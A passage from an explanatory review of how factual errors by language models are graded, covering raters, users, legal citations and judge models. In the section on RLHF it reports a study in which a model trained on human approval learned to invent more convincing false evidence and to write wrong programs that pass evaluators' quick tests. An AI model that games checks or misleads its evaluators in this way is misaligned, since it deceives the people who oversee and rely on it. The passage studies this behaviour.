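Models often answer questions that leave out information without saying what they assumed. Sadi and colleagues also asked each of their questions with its main subject removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information only 5.7% of the time. Few of the questions were about figures, but a model that behaved this way would give a population without saying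 which census it came from.

Even a complete question can have more than one defensible answer when sources disagree or guidelines change. In the cardiology audit, 87 of 606 suspected errors turned out to be differences between sources or guideline versions.

### Giving credit for vaguer answers

A vaguer answer can be true when a precise one is false. A grader who accepts only 3,862 as the town's population marks "between 3,000 and 5,000" wrong along with 4,217, even though the range is correct. GRANOLA, a grading method developed by Yona and colleagues, separates the two by giving each question a list of correct answers ordered from most to least specific. For the town, the list might be 3,862, "about 3,900" and "between 3,000 and 5,000".

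GRANOLA gives two scores. Accuracy is 1 if the reply matches any answer on the list and 0 if it matches none. Informativeness depends on the position i of the most specific answer that the reply matches:

informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1))

The evaluator chooses λ, which sets how quickly credit falls as answers become vaguer. With λ at 0.5, the three answers about the town would score 1, 0.61 and 0.37. A reply that matches nothing scores 0, as does "I don't know".

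Yona and colleagues applied the method to 12,452 questions whose answers are people, places and other named things, using a language model to write the vaguer answers. They checked 358 of these answers by hand and found no factual errors, although some were too vague to be useful or out of order. When Google's PaLM 2 models answered normally, accepting vaguer answers raised accuracy by only about five percentage points, because the models nearly always gave specific answers, right or wrong. The gain was nearly 20 points when the researchers sampled several answers and had a model state what those answers had in common, which for Mark Bils would be "1958".

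For the smaller PaLM 2 model, this sampling procedure cut wrong answers from 50% to about 36%. Allowing "I don't know" as an answer reduced errors by about as much but left up to 20% of the questions unanswered, compared with 7% under sampling.

Later methods make long answers vaguer one claim at a time, and need some way to measure how much information is left. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure it by how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

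information = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that type)

Of about 12.4 million people in the database Wikidata, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. In a hypothetical register of 10,000 towns, where two have exactly 3,862 inhabitants and 1,500 have between 3,000 and 5,000, the exact figure would score 0.92 and the range 0.21. The range is more likely to be correct, but it carries less than a quarter of the information.

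Goren and colleagues had models rate their confidence in each claim, then either deleted the doubtful claims or replaced them with vaguer ones. They compared the two methods by their average error rate across different amounts of retained information. On biographies, replacing claims gave an error rate 21% lower than deleting them, averaged over five models, and 36% lower for GPT-5.2.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller advantage in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*. In GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts, evidence supported 92.3% of the claims. Making doubtful claims vaguer, or deleting them if the vaguer version was still doubtful, raised that to 98.7%. Deleting all the doubtful claims instead raised it to 98.8%. The first method kept 93.8% of the original detail and the second kept 92.5%, but these figures depend on the researchers' decision to count a vaguer claim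 as 60% of the original.

Vaguer answers are also easier to guess. In tests by Yona and colleagues, accuracy on exact answers fell steeply for subjects with few Wikipedia page views, but accuracy with vaguer answers levelled off when the model combined its samples. They conclude that the model has coarse knowledge of rare subjects, but concede that a model could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name. Similarly, a model that has never encountered the town could answer "a few thousand" and quite often be right. An evaluator can estimate how much of a score is due to such guessing by answering "a few thousand" for every town in the set and counting how often that is right.

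## How do plausible false answers mislead people?

Developers pay raters to score model answers, and use the scores to compare and train models. Users decide for themselves whether to believe an answer. Both groups accept many false answers. Raters have limited time to check them, while users often could look something up but don't.

### What paid raters miss

An assertive tone makes raters less likely to notice factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the resulting news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the researchers more carefully marked a sample of 300. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did overall, and the gap was larger for assertive texts than for cautious ones.

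The crowdworkers also thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without instructions about tone. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts, probably because those texts were shorter and made fewer claims. But the researchers knew what they were testing, so their marks are not a neutral reference.

In another test, one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of fault and a second group gave the same texts an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. General impressions also affected the marks for accuracy. Raters marked a text as less factual when it had been written for a different request, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request.

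Developers also train models on such judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict the ratings, and adjust the original model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. They used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice.

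They tried two reward models, a task-specific one that predicted people's judgements of such arguments and a general one that predicted which chatbot replies people prefer. They then showed 35 evaluators the passage and the model's argument, and gave them three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

| Reward model | False acceptance before RLHF | False acceptance after RLHF | Change in share of all answers approved |
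|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| General | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |

The starting rates differ because each comparison uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The model's accuracy barely changed. Evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all the answers the model gave after training with the task-specific reward model, which is worse than random guessing.

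These evaluators had the source, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes. The experiment therefore shows the effect of time pressure and persuasion, not of a missing source. Someone rating a claim about an obscure town has no passage to search, even with unlimited time.

The evaluators' comments suggest why the trained model was more convincing. The original model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented better evidence. On a question about open-access publishing, it made up economic statistics that an evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its accuracy rose and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed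 ratings, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seem to have caused the problem.

### Does training on ratings reward obscure fabrication?

Raters can penalise only the errors they notice. A rater will probably mark down an answer that gives the wrong birthplace for a famous poet, but accept one that invents a population of 4,217 for a little-known town. Training on these ratings would then discourage invention about famous subjects and encourage it about obscure ones.

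The incentive could be strong, as an invented example shows. Suppose raters give 1 point to every answer they accept, including all correct ones, 0 to an answer they recognise as false, and 0.3 to "I don't know". If a guess has probability c of being right and raters catch a share d of false answers, the average score for guessing is

c + (1 − c)(1 − d)

For a guess with a 5% chance of being right, this gives:

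| Subject | False answers that raters catch | Average score for guessing | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 90% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Obscure | 5% | 0.95 | 0.30 |

Training on these scores would teach the model to abstain on the famous subject and guess on the obscure one. To prevent this, raters would have to score "I don't know" above 0.95, almost as high as an answer they believe. But the raters in Hosking and colleagues' test penalised refusals more than any other fault. Replacing raters with a judge model may not help, since judge models can also overrate false answers.

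Experiments support part of this argument. Raters do miss factual errors, and Wen and colleagues showed that training on human judgements can make wrong answers more acceptable without making the model more accurate. They found the same with computer programs. Evaluators in their pilot had mostly relied on simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing only the two simplest tests of each program. The model learned to avoid the errors that a quick check catches. Some of its wrong programs passed every test that evaluators wrote, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

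The evidence that ratings make models more assertive is weaker, and Hosking and colleagues call it preliminary. Llama 2 13B Chat, trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts earned the same quality scores. The models also differed in other ways, so the preference training may not be the reason.

Neither team compared famous subjects with obscure ones, so it is still an inference that raters' ignorance of obscure subjects leads models to invent more about them. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on ratings from people with access to sources and one on ratings from people without, and compare how often each invents obscure facts. Chatbots do reject absurd claims about famous subjects and invent details about obscure ones, but this could be because their training data contains more about famous subjects. Kalai and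 colleagues argue that pretraining already produces false statements about rarely documented facts. If so, the ratings would at most explain why later training fails to remove these errors or makes them worse.

### How well do users tell right answers from wrong ones?

Users are barely better than chance at recognising wrong answers from the text alone, even when the model's internal confidence is a fair indication of whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. They compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which chatbots do not normally display.

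Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model and questions | AUC of people's estimates | AUC of the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.592 | 0.781 |

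On the multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. They then had to answer these questions themselves, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, like most people who ask about an obscure town.

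Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling which were correct. The researchers asked the models for long explanations, short ones, or just a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People trusted answers with long explanations most and bare statements least. Their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, measured by AUC, was about the same for long explanations (0.54) and bare statements (0.57). Length therefore seems to add credibility much as precision does.

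These models are old, and the researchers chose questions spread evenly across all levels of model confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. Users who mostly ask easy questions would overestimate a model's accuracy by less. But on obscure subjects, accuracy can be this low or lower.

### How often do users check?

Most chatbot users say they check some answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. In the survey, 39 people said they never checked answers and 14 said they always did. The most common method was to look for more information online.

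On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they check answers only when something seems obviously false. A user who follows that rule will rarely check an invented population figure, because it usually looks plausible. About 19% said they had received no inaccurate answers in the past 30 days, but they could report only the errors they had noticed.

Survey participants in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) claimed to check much more. 68.0% said they always verify factual content, and 51.6% said the same of numbers. The wording may explain some of the difference, because participants were asked which kinds of output they "always verify", which may have prompted them to name some.

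Researchers appear to find less checking when they observe people's behavior directly. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students use nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers. For every chatbot, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references. They paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with less accurate references. The group was very small, but unlike ordinary users, these students were told to judge accuracy.

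Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on their attitudes than their skill. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), existing trust in chatbots best predicted whether people checked, and those with high trust tended not to consult outside sources. Knowledge of how chatbots work did not predict checking, but it helped people reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

Asking a chatbot a question only once may also give a misleading idea of its reliability. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Its staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions against their own benchmark answers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive political questions. But some answers presented outdated policies or figures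 as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent. A user who doesn't know that a rule has changed, or that it differs in Scotland, wouldn't notice the error.

The questions ranged from simple facts to topics such as voter ID and asylum support, so the fact-checkers could find good sources. The results don't give an error rate for obscure subjects, where benchmark answers would be hard to write.

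### Invented citations in court

Judges and opposing lawyers often look up the cases that a court filing cites, and so discover some that a model invented and its user accepted. No lawyer knows every past case, and an interviewee in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) says that the only way to know whether a citation exists is to check it.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. One of the earliest is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York in which lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the opposing side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

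The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it had 2,334 by 23 November. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that people representing themselves account for most of the cases, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

New cases have declined during 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered".

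The counts can't show how often models invent citations. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so filings that nobody checked are missing. Nobody knows how many filings relied on AI, and recent counts may rise as more decisions are found.

Other evidence gives some reason to doubt that better models explain the whole fall. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks and looked up more than 8,000 of their citations. Early GPT-4o models invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5 models, but GPT-5.1 invented significantly more than early GPT-4o models, at 6.57%. At that rate, a brief with ten citations would have a 49% chance of containing at least one invented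 case, if errors are independent. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so current models may do better.

The newer models in that test also cited more cases per document, and less familiar ones that can take longer to verify. Courts may be missing other errors. A US federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A reader can detect an invented case by searching for its name, but has to open a real one to discover that a quotation isn't in it.

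### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Telling users how confident a model is can help if the wording matches its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had models include "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" in their answers, and people's estimates of the models' accuracy followed the wording closely. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't show which one is right. This second analysis was a simulation based on existing responses, not a trial of a chatbot that adjusts its wording.

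In a study of 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues tested several ways of showing a chatbot's confidence and sources. Each person saw one chatbot exchange about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong. The wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and gave an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared instead of 2.

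| What differed | Average perceived accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Right answer / wrong answer | 3.78 / 3.63 |
| High-confidence indicator / low-confidence indicator | 3.77 / 3.62 |

Changing the confidence indicator from low to high moved people's ratings as much as changing the answer from wrong to right, though both effects were small. The researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the experiment measured how far people follow an indicator, not how much an accurate one would help. They found no significant difference in perceived accuracy between labels, percentages, source icons and no indicator. When people learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell further if the chatbot had expressed high confidence.

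Confidence figures can also mislead because people read them in different ways. In eight interviews, some people thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Highlighting doubtful parts of an answer has had mixed results. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Do and colleagues in which colouring passages by their likely accuracy made answers easier to check and increased trust. In another experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. An evaluator who measured only how many false answers people rejected would miss the increase in right answers rejected.

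Links to sources help mainly when people open them. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (not the team that studied precise numbers) in which sources made people more confident and seemed to make the chatbot more credible. People who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the answer, but they still accepted some wrong ones. Other experiments found that people often ignore links, and that more people look at the evidence when it appears within the answer, for example in a drop-down panel. Links can also fail because chatbots sometimes misrepresent a source or invent one.

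Software can do some of the checking for legal citations. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. Hicks explains that the tool can't show whether a real case supports the argument or whether a later court has overturned it. A missing match is evidence against a citation only because the database is so large. A similar search for an obscure town's population could easily find nothing even if the model's figure were right.

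## Can another language model judge an answer without an answer key?

A judge model costs much less than a human rater and has learned from far more text than any person could read. It can reject 4,217 as the town's population if it has learned the census figure. Otherwise, it can only go by how the answer looks, as a human rater would.

Evaluators usually give the judge some instructions, the question and the answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) told their judges to be objective, identify any mistakes, explain their analysis and then rule the answer correct or incorrect. In another version of the prompt, they added a reference answer, said it was always correct, and told the judges to start by comparing the answer with it.

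Without a reference answer, the judge can use only its own knowledge and the style of the answer, such as its wording and level of detail. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) describes the use of knowledge as implicit re-solving. The judge answers the question itself and checks whether the two answers match, so grading an answer is as hard as giving one.

A judge that doesn't know the answer may still accept a reply because it looks right. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge knows the answers to a share k of the questions and grades those perfectly. On the rest, it accepts a share g of the replies, whether they are right or wrong. It then accepts

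k + (1 − k)·g of the right answers

(1 − k)·g of the wrong answers

The difference between these two rates is k, so the judge can separate right from wrong only as far as its own knowledge goes. With g at 80%:

| Subjects | Questions the judge can answer (k) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 90% | 98% | 8% |
| Obscure | 5% | 81% | 76% |

If 200 of 1,000 answers about obscure towns are right, this judge accepts 162 right answers and 608 wrong ones, so the evaluator reports an accuracy of 77% instead of 20%. A stricter prompt wouldn't solve the problem. If it lowered g to 10%, the judge would accept only 105 answers, 76 of them wrong, and would reject most of the right answers.

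### Correcting agreement for chance

Researchers test judges by comparing their verdicts with those of experts or with a hidden answer key. The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading when most answers are wrong. Suppose experts check 100 answers and find that 20 are right. A judge that marks every answer wrong agrees with them 80% of the time. A judge that marks 30 answers right, including 15 of the 20 right ones, also agrees with them 80% of the time, but only this second judge shows any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

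Cohen's kappa (κ) takes account of the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its numbers of right and wrong verdicts but assigned them at random. For the judge that marks 30 answers right, it is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.62, so κ is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47. For the judge that marks everything wrong, chance agreement is 0.80, the same as its observed agreement, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1.

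### Grading questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions. They took 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from an existing test, MT-Bench, and worked with experts to write 160 on business and finance. Three analysts graded each answer using a correct reference answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the remaining answers with no reference, with a reference the grading model had written itself, or with one written by a person. The κ values below come from the April 2026 version of the paper.

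| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's verdicts on questions it could not answer were only slightly better than chance unless it had a human reference. The first version of the paper reported a smaller difference for those questions, 0.21 without a reference and 0.67 with a human one. The estimates are uncertain because GPT-4o failed relatively few questions, but four of the five judges showed a clear drop. The fifth, Yi 1.5 34B, agreed poorly with the analysts even on questions it could answer.

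The reference mattered more than the quality of the judge. Across all questions, the small Qwen model reached a κ of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with references it had written itself. GPT-4o's references worked about as well as human ones once people had confirmed they were correct. Unchecked references are risky because a slightly wrong one can be worse than none, and 15 of the 40 that GPT-4 had originally written for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or inconsistent.

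On average, judges also accepted more wrong answers when grading themselves than when grading other models, especially when they had no reference answer or had written the reference themselves. An evaluator who asks a model to check its own population figures should therefore expect it to approve too many.

These results are discouraging for obscure topics, where the evaluator often has no key and the judge is unlikely to know the answers. An overall score can hide this problem if the judge can answer most of the questions. GPT-4o could answer about 70% of them, so its overall κ without a reference, 0.47, was almost the same as its κ on the questions it could answer. If all the questions were about obscure towns, it might be able to answer almost none of them.

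But none of the questions tested knowledge of obscure facts. A judge that can't solve a finance problem may still detect a faulty step in a solution, but an answer that is just a population figure has no steps to check. Judges may therefore do even worse on obscure facts, though this is an inference. The judges all date from 2024, and newer models could answer more of the finance questions, but newer models are still much less accurate on rare subjects than on common ones.

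### Which way do judges err?

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) found that, without a reference answer, the language models they tested as judges tended to credit wrong answers in all three languages studied. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. The researchers compared some of the new verdicts with human ones, and the two generally agreed, which suggests that the earlier verdicts had been wrong.

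Judges that give scores instead of verdicts can be generous too. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate pairs of responses in which one was already known to be preferred. On a scale of 1 to 10, some judges gave even the rejected responses an average of between 7 and 8. Crowding near the top of the scale also produced many ties. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B gave both responses the same score in more than 40% of pairs. When asked to rate each response ten times, even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time.

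Girrbach and colleagues got finer scores by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. If the judge gives an 8 a 60% probability and a 9 a 40% probability, the score is 8.4. This improved the judge's accuracy at picking the better response by up to five percentage points. However, "better" meant preferred for general quality, not just truth, and a finer score can't supply a fact the judge never learned, such as a population figure.

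Some judges instead reject too many right answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 pairs of right and false answers from HaluEval, the dataset whose false answers ChatGPT was instructed to write. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false answers the judge flagged and the share of right answers it did not flag. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

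| Material shown with the question and answer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reference answer | 0.919 |
| Background knowledge that supports the right answer | 0.852 |
| Neither | 0.645 |

The reference had a built-in advantage because correct answers repeat it almost word for word, which makes them easy for the judge to accept. But the judge also caught slightly more of the false answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the background knowledge (85.0%). A reference helps less when many different answers are acceptable. When the judge checked news summaries against the original article, adding a human-written summary as a reference lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge flagged true sentences that the reference left out.

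Given neither a reference nor background knowledge, the judge flagged 54% of the right answers as false. When Kumar and colleagues also removed the question, it flagged 20% of them, and its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145. They attribute this to the judge forming its own idea of the answer from the question, then rejecting right answers that didn't match. A judge that implicitly re-solved the question and often got it wrong would behave this way. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment does not establish the cause.

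The prompt and the choice of model both affect how a judge without an answer key treats answers it can't verify, so an evaluator can't assume that the judge will always overestimate accuracy.

### Would a stronger judge solve the problem?

A stronger judge helps, but much less than a reference answer does. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* compares Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model from 2026, with two small open models as judges. The questions ask for figures from the research literature on a type of solar cell, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices. The researchers calculated the right answers from 45,441 device records. They graded 4,530 answers from six systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, and found 20.4% correct.

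| Judge | κ with the key | κ without it | Wrong answers accepted without the key | Right answers rejected without the key | Share of accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 26% |

The last column follows from the two before it and the true accuracy of 20.4%. Approval from either small model was of little use to an evaluator, since it raised the chance that an answer was right only from about 20% to 25%. Approval from Claude raised it to 62%. Without a reference, Claude's verdicts matched the key 84.9% of the time, but a judge that rejected every answer would have matched it 79.6% of the time.

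The two small judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, both ranked the closed-book system first, although its accuracy of 4.2% was the lowest of the six systems. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of the system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. The closed-book system was Qwen3-14B answering from memory, so Qwen3-14B was grading its own answers.

Claude was most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came from the best system, which calculated its answers by querying a database. Claude accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers and estimated the system's accuracy at 66.4%, when it was actually 52.6%. On questions about trends and comparisons between materials, Claude's verdicts were no better than chance. These questions require combining many papers, so they are harder to answer from memory than a question about a single census figure. But a judge may be just as unlikely to know a census figure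 that appears in only one printed volume.

Paying for a better judge made even less difference when Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on 1,100 claims that people had already checked against documents. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The test somewhat understates the value of a judge's knowledge, because a judge without the document can't always know whether a claim matches it.

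A strong model's memory can be quite useful for checking other obscure facts. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tests models on claims from PopQA, a question set that includes many little-known subjects. Without any documents, GPT-4.1 scored 84.7 out of 100 at ranking true claims above false ones, while the small model Phi-4-mini scored 78.0 with retrieved documents. GPT-4.1 scored 99.5 on a simpler set of claims about cities. PopQA's facts come from a public database, so they too are better documented than many obscure facts. A good ranking also does not provide a cutoff for separating true claims from false ones.

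A strong judge can also distort comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model's own answers to grade the others. The judges overestimated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer correct whenever it matched their own. They underestimated more accurate models because they marked right answers wrong when their own answers differed. The overestimates were often larger for models from the same company as the judge. Shared wrong answers are probably a bigger problem for questions with few plausible answers, such as which county a town is in, than for questions about population, where two models would rarely invent the same figure.

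### Would a panel of judges solve it?

Several judges are more reliable than one if they make different mistakes. If three judges each accept 30% of wrong answers independently, all three will accept the same wrong answer only 2.7% of the time. In practice, language models tend to make the same mistakes.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small models as judges of true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and of false versions made by changing a number or a name. The judges saw no references. All three accepted the same altered number 3.13 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. For altered names, the ratio was 18.13. Because these are ratios rather than acceptance rates, they don't show that the panel accepted altered names more often than altered numbers. When the same judges received trusted references, they never unanimously accepted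 an altered claim.

The numbers result is especially relevant to the census question. Judges that haven't learned the town's population can all wrongly accept 4,217 because it looks plausible, even if they haven't learned the same false figure. An evaluator who reviews only answers the judges disagree on would miss every such case.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If k now stands for the number of judges and φ for the average correlation between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is

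k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

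On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But an evaluator without a key can't tell which judge is best, so a panel can still be a reasonable precaution against choosing a bad one. Asking the same model repeatedly offers less protection. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen model was 46.3% accurate with one vote and 48.2% accurate with five.

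Newer and more varied judges also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary judge models with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted verdict without writing text. They expected the two kinds of model to fail on different items. They took each decision model's most confident errors and counted how often three recent judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong verdict.

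| Decision model | Errors repeated by the other judges | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% and 79.8% of these errors. No panel was significantly more accurate than its best member. The judges were grading essays, conversations and other texts against written criteria rather than checking facts. Human raters had also disagreed about most of Jev's confident errors, so some of them may be matters of opinion. The experiment shows that a different design doesn't guarantee different mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often judges would accept the same invented fact.

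### When is a judge without a key still useful?

A judge can be useful on questions that it can answer itself. Before relying on a judge, an evaluator can have it answer a sample of questions with known answers, then grade other models' answers to them. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend first calibrating judges on a sample with reference answers. The sample has to cover the same kind of subject as the rest of the questions, because a judge that grades answers about large cities well may grade answers about small towns badly. The evaluator can also use the judge's error rates on the sample to correct the estimated accuracy of the models being graded, as Lee and colleagues do.

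Some errors are easier to detect than to avoid. *Competence, Not Accuracy* gives the examples of checking units, a boundary condition or a single step of a proof. A judge that doesn't know a town's population can still notice that the male and female counts in an answer don't add up to the stated total. A written criterion or outside evidence supplied by the evaluator also gives the judge something to check the answer against.

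A reasonably strong judge can also help a person decide which answers to look up first. In the solar-cell test, about 8% of the answers that Claude rejected were right, compared with 62% of those it accepted. An evaluator who wanted a list of right answers could look up only the accepted ones, but would miss the 30.7% of right answers that Claude rejected.

Zhou and Lin propose a similar rule for panels. The evaluator first measures how often the judges accept the same false claims in a labelled sample. If they often do, the panel re-examines every claim it accepted, this time with a reference; otherwise, its verdicts stand. On a control set where the verdicts stood, this avoided reference lookups for about 28% of the claims, and the share of false claims accepted rose by only 0.4 percentage points. The method still needs references for the sample, and the researchers warn that evaluators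 must repeat the measurement when the kind of claim changes.

Using an uninformed judge's criticisms to improve answers is riskier than using its verdicts to sort them. Kumar and colleagues had a small model revise its answers to HaluEval questions after criticism from a judge that saw the question but not the background knowledge. The revised answers were less accurate than the originals.

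## Do a model's own repeated answers and internal signals reveal errors?

A judge model can reject a false answer only if it has the relevant knowledge, but the answering model's own responses and internal signals may reveal uncertainty. If it gives a different population for the same place each time it is asked, at most one of the figures is right. An evaluator can also ask the model how confident it is, or examine the numbers it computes while answering. None of these checks requires a reference answer to the question being tested, although one requires labelled examples in advance.

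### How the methods work

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares a model's answer with other answers to the same prompt. The intuition, as Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Consistency Is the Key*, is that when a model has invented something, its other answers are likely to diverge. The evaluator samples several more answers with some randomness and checks each sentence of the main answer against each sample. The more samples fail to support a sentence, the more suspect it is. In one version, a language model does the comparing.

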